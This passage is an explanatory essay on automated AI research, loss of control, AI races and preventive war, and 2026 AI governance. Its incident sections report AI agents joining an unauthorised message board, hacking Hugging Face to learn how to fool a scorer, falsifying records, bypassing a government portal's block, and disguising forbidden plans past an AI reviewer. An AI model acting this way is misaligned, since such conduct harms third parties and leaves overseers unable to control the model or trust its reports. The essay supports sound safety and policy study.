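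Requiring a person to approve each step may not help much. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers will find it hard to overrule a far more capable system that argues its successor is safe.

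When new models arrive faster, there is less time to find mistakes in each one. If they arrive once a year, taking ten weeks to investigate a fault does little harm. If they arrive every six weeks, a faulty model will have helped to build another before anyone understands the fault, unless the company waits before using each new model for research.

Self-improvement could also speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond, as Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why capabilities research and safety research might differ. Researchers can measure a gain in capability quickly by running a benchmark. The equivalent test of alignment would be to give a model the chance to cause serious harm and see whether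 it does. Nobody can run that test safely, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

Small risks add up over many generations. If each new model had a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody caught, and later models inherited it, the tenth model would have about a 40% chance of having at least one such flaw. A more capable successor might find and remove inherited flaws. Flaws are most likely to persist if they affect how models are checked for flaws.

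### What voters and other states could lose

Gradual disempowerment could leave citizens with votes that change little. After a loss of control, even a new government determined to change course could not correct the systems or switch them off, and there would be no dictator to overthrow or put on trial.

Conitzer describes an extreme version in which the AI reasons in concepts that people cannot grasp. Even a well-meaning AI could then learn little by consulting people. He compares this to asking a dog whether the household should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has preferences about dinner and walks but can't understand the choice. Elections would be of little use to citizens in that position.

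An AI system could threaten peace long before it could run a government, because it could break into a government's computers much sooner. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. A state attacked by such a network would have to work out whether another state had ordered the attack.

Current models do not appear able to cause a human catastrophe, according to the Harvard Gazette. But several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on the narrower question of whether AI systems stay within their instructions.

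### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models and data. No person had directed the attack, in which the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

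METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had quickly found a way to cheat on the test but reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained that way. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. However, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the version of the scorer in use did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

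OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents also increasingly tried to probe beyond the limits of their tasks. The tests included tasks that may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

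This is strong evidence that current AI systems can break rules together, on a large scale, in pursuit of a goal that no person gave them, but much weaker evidence that they seek lasting power. Some agents did abandon their own tasks to gather access and information for what they called the "swarm", and such access is useful for almost any aim. But most of the activity was aimed only at passing a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

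The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false output, though the examples that investigators found were easy to spot. This output was meant to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people. But people use the same records to find out what an agent did, so a system that learned to falsify them well could mislead its developers too.

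The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR has since called for fuller inquiries into such incidents. The Decoder says these should examine whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, which nobody has established for this attack.

OpenAI also took about ten weeks to understand what was happening. The first message appeared on 12 May, and one team noticed some of the activity later that month, but the company did not connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July. People still supervised AI research at OpenAI during those weeks, but a faster, more automated laboratory could have trained a successor model in the same time.

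### An Australian health portal and a shelved model

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

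Even so, the case is worrying because the agent was doing ordinary research, not taking a hacking test. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The government's systems did not detect the breach, and OpenAI did not report it until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Australia, an American ally, treated the breach as a company's failure, but a rival state might have been less willing to believe that nobody ordered it.

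In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Persistence makes an agent useful but also more likely to push past a limit, so a more capable model does not necessarily behave better.

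Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, raised similar concerns. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway. However, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

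OpenAI's checks worked on GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company found the model's deceptive behaviour and cancelled its planned release. Nothing OpenAI reported suggests that the model was trying to gain power. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model and use further training to correct the behaviour. If that training only hides the tendency to deceive, later versions could inherit it.

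### Ordinary security faults or something new

Some observers see these events mainly as failures of computer security and management. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, emphasises gaps in monitoring and missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

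This view is right about prevention, since an agent with no connection to the outside world can't attack another company, whatever its aims, and OpenAI could have isolated its agents better. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because an ordinary software fault doesn't create another way out after an engineer fixes it. In early July OpenAI closed one route and cleared the message board without grasping its significance, and by 8 July agents had set up another. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

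Human engineers can contain a badly aligned model if they understand the barriers around it. But as automation increases, AI may write and monitor much of a laboratory's security software. The barriers would then depend partly on the alignment of the systems they are supposed to contain.

### AI as a safety researcher

Automation could also strengthen control, because AI can do safety research. The best evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covers ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on one chip for about half an hour at a time and shared their results. A separate program scored each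 method on several public benchmarks and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, their top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

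Another of their experiments more closely resembles the research loop. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrected model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some of that training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can help correct a stronger successor.

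The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in a few it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

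All ten failures already had tests, so the agents had a score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that the same approach can show that a new, more capable model is safe overall. Someone has to judge what the tests imply about untested situations, and people are often bad at such judgements. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. An automated safety programme could therefore produce a convincing but wrong assessment even without sabotage.

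Using more AI reviewers may not solve this. If ten independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be about one in ten million. If the reviewers were copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as 20%.

Chen and colleagues also expect some safety research to be slower. Harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could keep improving but still fall behind capabilities.

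Conitzer goes further and says that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". If people handed over all of it, their last alignment work would be building the automated researcher, and everything afterwards would depend on how well they had built it. He accepts that some automated safety work would be better than none if companies start the self-improvement loop anyway.

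The experiments support a more modest arrangement, which Chen and colleagues favour, in which people choose or build the tests, AI searches for methods that pass them, and people refine the most promising results. This keeps people in charge of the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, but it limits the pace to what people can manage, and a company would have to accept that delay while its rivals kept going.

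## How a race to automate AI research could endanger peace

A company or state that slows down to check its AI systems may fall behind its rivals, but a state can also use force. If its leaders believe that a rival's automated laboratories will soon put their country permanently behind, they may try to stop those laboratories while they still can.

### Why a weakening state might attack

Because war wastes lives and money, two states in a dispute could usually both do better by agreeing to roughly the division that fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail to agree. States hide or exaggerate their strength, so they may disagree about who would win. They also can't rely on each other's promises, because no court or police force can enforce them.

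Preventive war comes from unreliable promises. A state that is growing stronger might try to avoid an attack by promising not to use its future strength to demand more. Once it is stronger, it will gain by breaking the promise, and its weakening rival knows this in advance. The rival attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of five periods. If they fight, each suffers damage worth 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize from that period on. One state has a 50% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 20% chance from the second period onwards. Fighting in the first period is worth 5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 to it. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. After that, the rival only has to match what it could get by fighting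 in the second period, which is 4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.7, so the state does better by fighting immediately, whatever its rival offers in the first period.

If the chance of winning falls only to 40%, waiting can be worth 1 + 4 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 2.5, and peace can hold. The table shows two more cases.

| Change in the state's chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most it can get by waiting |
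|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20%, all at once | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% to 40%, all at once | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 50% to 20%, in four equal steps | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 50% to 20%, all at once | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the state loses as much strength as in the first, but slowly enough that its rival can compensate it along the way. In the last row, war is so costly that one good period is worth more than fighting, even if the rival takes everything afterwards. Small costs make no difference in this example because they reduce the value of fighting now and of bargaining later by the same amount. Attacking stops being the better choice only when war costs more than 1.5.

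Fearon's own model has no last period. Each period counts for less than the one before it by a factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the rising state's chance of victory goes from p₁ to p₂, and war costs the other state c, then attacking pays when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

For a state that cares a lot about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. Even a small sudden shift can then be enough, because one period of concessions can't make up for an endless series of worse periods.

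German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans, and Russia had no believable way to promise that it wouldn't. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war over an existing quarrel, but he doesn't think it produced the First World War by itself. If AI contributes to a war between the United States and China, it may well do so in the same way, by making one side more willing to take chances over Taiwan.

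Secrecy could add to the danger. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia about how the two armies compared, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. Russia therefore conceded too little to avert war. A state that had used AI to find a way into its rival's military networks would face the same problem, because proving it had access would show the rival which vulnerabilities to fix. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to the approach of superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war, mainly because states cannot trust each other's promises.

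### Why a lead in AI research might look decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could cause a sudden shift in power. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They describe two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's power and water supplies. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the deterrent, perhaps by locating hidden submarines or intercepting every missile.

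Nobody has built these weapons. The larger claim is that superintelligence would speed up all military invention, so its owner would not need to predict which weapon would matter. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The research loop could turn the third row of the table into the first.

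Rivals would also have reason to worry if the leading state lost control of its systems, since the damage might spread beyond its borders. But fear of losing a race can make governments accept that risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that the chance of igniting the atmosphere had to be no higher than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk above 10% of losing control if they considered losing the race just as bad.

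The race resembles what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Abraham, Kavner and Moon analyse the choice facing Washington and Beijing in these terms in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research institute. The dilemma depends on how much each side expects to gain by winning. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also considers dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

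Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more for peace than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and international relations. The newsletter Import AI, discussing another RAND study, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Warning governments about an intelligence explosion is therefore risky, because a government that takes the warning seriously may prepare safeguards, an attack or both.

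### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the same fear could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and since every state would expect this, none would try.

The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what a project was doing. Hackers or bribed insiders might then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, first through hacking and then with missiles. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

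Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its AI project from attack. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore think MAIM already describes the great powers' situation. They consider missile strikes probably unnecessary, but advise states to develop better cyberattacks on AI projects.

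Under MAIM, a state has to strike before the harm occurs, based on a forecast about someone else's research, whereas retaliation under mutual assured destruction follows an unmistakable attack. MAIM prevents a bid for dominance by threatening the kind of preventive attack that Fearon's theory warns about.

### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

Such a forecast requires good information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to disrupt it. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal records, could only roughly estimate how much the company had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

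Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose most of them. Stolen messages could reveal a company's plans but might not show how close it was to a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. An AI inspector might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project kept to the rules, though they admit that this idea is speculative.

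The trigger for sabotage is also vague. Automation arrives gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion happens at a definite moment. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within six months, but the company did not begin a bid for dominance on any particular day in that period. Under MAIM, a state should expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project unacceptable, so the most nervous government would set the limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to spell out the steps of escalation and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but it also lists defining thresholds among its "wicked problems", which have no clean solution.

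Sabotage may fail. The United States carried out cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. An AI developer could restore a sabotaged model from an earlier copy, fix the security flaw and continue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if AI makes projects very resistant to covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, which the paper regards as dangerously unstable. A state falling behind would have to choose between accepting its position and bombing a nuclear power.

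To avoid that choice, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have many cyberattacks available and to put their largest data centres far from cities. They point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help to hide an attack. But a government might then mistake sabotage for a software bug and miss the warning or, having learned to expect sabotage, retaliate for a real bug. An AI agent that attacked a foreign network without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, could look like a rival's first attack.

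Instead of depending on threats, a state could protect its laboratories. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists hiding them, hardening them and building spares. He warns that this is expensive and that an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Some attacks on AI projects would be so cheap that a rival might try them even with little hope of success. Good protection would also undermine MAIM, which works only while every project is visible and vulnerable.

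Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, still favour resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a direct reply to MAIM, proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats. Resilience has the advantage that a state can build it alone. Restraint raises Fearon's difficulty again, because the state that benefits most from breaking the agreement is the one the others would find hardest to punish.

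### What nuclear weapons change

Thirty years after his paper on war, Fearon wrote about AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, since no policy could protect against such an AI. He instead asks what would be hard even for a superintelligent system, and concludes that disarming a well-prepared nuclear state would be.

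A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. If it had 200 targets and a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all would be about 13%. At 99.9% per target, it would be about 82%, still leaving almost a one in five chance that at least one weapon survives. Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so the attacker would not know which figure was right. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or, in the extreme, hide weapons inside the attacker's country.

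North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon infers that even an enormous economic or technological lead wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another, or coerce it on matters it considers vital.

If he is right, nuclear weapons weaken the case for preventive war. They make attacking the leading state ruinous for the attacker, as in the last row of the table, and they limit what the leader could later demand, so the trailing state has less to lose by waiting. The same reasoning applies to a missile strike on a data centre, so an AI race between nuclear powers seems more likely to lead to covert sabotage than open war.

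This protection has gaps. Most states have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker seize territory that the other side values less than its survival, and gives the example of China disabling American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If AI weakened a state's deterrent without eliminating it, he expects that the state would build more weapons, which would create new dangers. He also offers no considered view in his chapter on AI systems that act on their own. Frightened leaders might not share his confidence. If China's government believed that American AI was about to locate its submarines, it could take dangerous measures even if the belief was false.

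The years after 1945 are the closest historical test. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and American leaders could expect to lose that advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not launch them. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held back. The Soviet Union did not attack while it was behind either, but spied on the American project and built its own bomb.

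The American nuclear monopoly was also less "decisive" than the word suggests, since the Soviet Union still felt able to blockade West Berlin in 1948. But the United States had few bombs in the early years and faced a large Soviet army in Europe, so it may have held back more because of the likely losses in a war than because states with such a lead generally show restraint. The Soviet Union could also expect to catch up, because an atomic bomb could not help design a better one. Automated AI research could help improve AI, so a trailing state might expect its rival's lead to grow.

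Mueller thinks China may prefer to follow closely behind. It could let American companies pay for the discoveries, copy what it can and count on putting the technology to use faster. In that case Beijing would have more to gain from stealing American research than from destroying it. The Soviet Union did something similar, but the strategy depends on the American lead staying short.

### How fast the balance could shift

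The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China's best models are about seven months behind America's. That lead is short compared with America's four-year nuclear monopoly, and at the old pace of progress it would hardly justify an attack.

As with a lead between companies, the seven-month gap would represent more progress at a faster pace, and it would widen if only one side sped up. If American developers doubled their pace for a year and Chinese developers did not, the gap would grow to about 19 months of progress at the old pace. However, METR has measured a doubling at only one company, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of a Chinese developer. Estimates of the gap also rely mostly on released models, while each government also has to worry about the other side's unreleased ones.

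A lead in AI models takes time to become a lead in weapons because militaries, like other users, adopt AI slowly. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions about how to use it. Mueller expects armed forces and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AI that can do most important tasks. Such delays would make power shift in several steps and leave more time for bargains. Cyberweapons are the main exception, because an attacker can use new software without building a factory.

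Other specialists disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, uncertain period before advanced AI arrives, when states misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Fearon's two causes of war help explain the disagreement. A shorter race might give states less time to misjudge each other's strength, but it would also make the shift in power more abrupt. The second effect looks more serious if an intelligence explosion is possible. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and neither companies nor governments have shown much of it.

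### Talks and chip controls in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington's official statement called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing's called them an "AI Dialogue".

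The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

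Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that sellers now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

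The Shenzhen meeting produced one new statement on AI and war. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency reported more broadly that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also reports an agreement on guardrails but doesn't explain what they require. By China's account, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough.

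The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in. But Washington would have to know about it in time, and OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the breach of the country's health portal. Human involvement in military decisions would also lower the risk of an accidental war, provided that the people involved had enough time to judge whether the machine's output was wrong.

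Neither measure addresses a state's fear of permanent weakness. In Fearon's model, a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. European powers once did something similar by letting rivals take compensating territory. Chip controls instead aim to preserve the American lead, and they give China reason to expect a wider gap. Their supporters could answer that a clear lead lets American companies be more careful, while a close race pushes everyone to hurry. That benefit depends on the companies using the lead to be careful, which the controls don't require. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only when they are no longer the most advanced.

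A promise of restraint would be easier to trust if the other side could check it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and make their military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. This could help control weapons, but it would not slow automated AI research, which uses the same chips and models as a commercial laboratory.

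Brundage's proposal is better suited to the loop. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could add up what a country's large data centres had done and look for computing that nobody could explain. But the allowance for unexplained computing would have to keep shrinking as software improved. If a state hid 5% of its compute and software then became ten times as efficient, the hidden chips could do half as much as all its chips did before. Brundage also notes that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate, research and carry out, which is longer than several forecasters now expect automating AI research to take.

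## Whether democratic oversight can keep pace

If treaties come too late, much depends on what each country does about its own developers. The sixth premise is that democratic institutions cannot adjust in time. Legislatures work more slowly than AI developers, and the developers hold most of the evidence that legislators need.

### Slow laws and private evidence

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could go from a toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. If a developer trained a new internal model every 60 days, it would train about twelve in the two years a bill might take to pass.

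Some of the delay was deliberate. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence justified binding rules, and worried that early government action was at least a year behind the technology.

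A legislature can decide what it wants to prevent and let an agency set and revise the technical limits, as it does for aircraft, instead of passing a new law for every model. An agency can move much faster than Congress, but only if it knows what is happening inside AI companies.

A regulator would currently know little about how far AI research has been automated. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of their research AI companies have automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. A regulator would need these figures to tell whether AI's improvements to itself are compounding or AI is just a useful set of research tools. Even METR, which saw some of these figures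 at Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence.

Developers used to be more open. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published the design and training method of GPT-3 in 2020. They argue that publishing such details would reveal little, because most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical trends. Even so, they would keep that disclosure voluntary and legally require only information about how companies manage risk. Companies would not have to reveal their methods, but the most useful evidence about the speed of the loop would be available only if they chose to publish it.

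### What existing rules say about internal models

Most legal duties start only at release. The EU AI Act, for instance, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that sells a powerful general-purpose model in Europe must assess its risks and report serious incidents, but a model it uses only to build other models may fall outside most of the law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own AI models. Large developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They also have to send regular summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't let the state stop a training run because of what developers report.

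Amodei groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. The New York law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Transparency laws also depend on companies reporting honestly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company will give the state one account and keep to itself the one it actually uses.

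Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no penalty.

In February, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the public was relying on faith in the laboratories, because no specific legal constraint applied to what they did with the systems produced by recursive self-improvement. He still opposed imposing standards at that point because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

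Two bills before Congress would require AI developers to disclose more information. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require them to explain publicly how they decide whether to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. Fist and colleagues recommend legislation of this kind. A 72-hour deadline would have helped with the Australian health portal incident, which OpenAI reported after twelve weeks, but it cannot help with incidents that a company has not noticed.

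### What governments could prepare

Governments can also prepare without deciding who is right about the intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work reasonably well whether AI research speeds up a little or a lot. They point out that AI research agents already have the same access to a laboratory's code, data and models as a trusted employee. Someone who secretly took control of an agent could influence the models it helps to build. A government could treat this as an insider threat, a kind of risk security agencies know well, even if it considers superintelligence a fantasy.

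An earlier proposal, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), addresses the same gap with recommendations for developers. It recommends that they understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even after automating that work. It also recommends that they be able to detect agents that misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run, and that they quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic dangers. OpenAI was slow to understand its agents' message boards, which suggests that even these minimum standards are hard for a leading developer to meet.

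Fist and colleagues set out five tests for any policy in this area:

- It should target only research that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should not slow the spread of existing AI.
- It should cost little if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.
- It should not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

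Their 23 recommendations include more expertise inside government, as well as technology for verifying agreements between states that don't trust each other. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, which could make those agreements harder to reach for the reasons in Fearon's theory.

There is a case for preparing early even if disaster is unlikely. Fist and colleagues worry that if governments wait, a sudden public backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

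### The calls to pace AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

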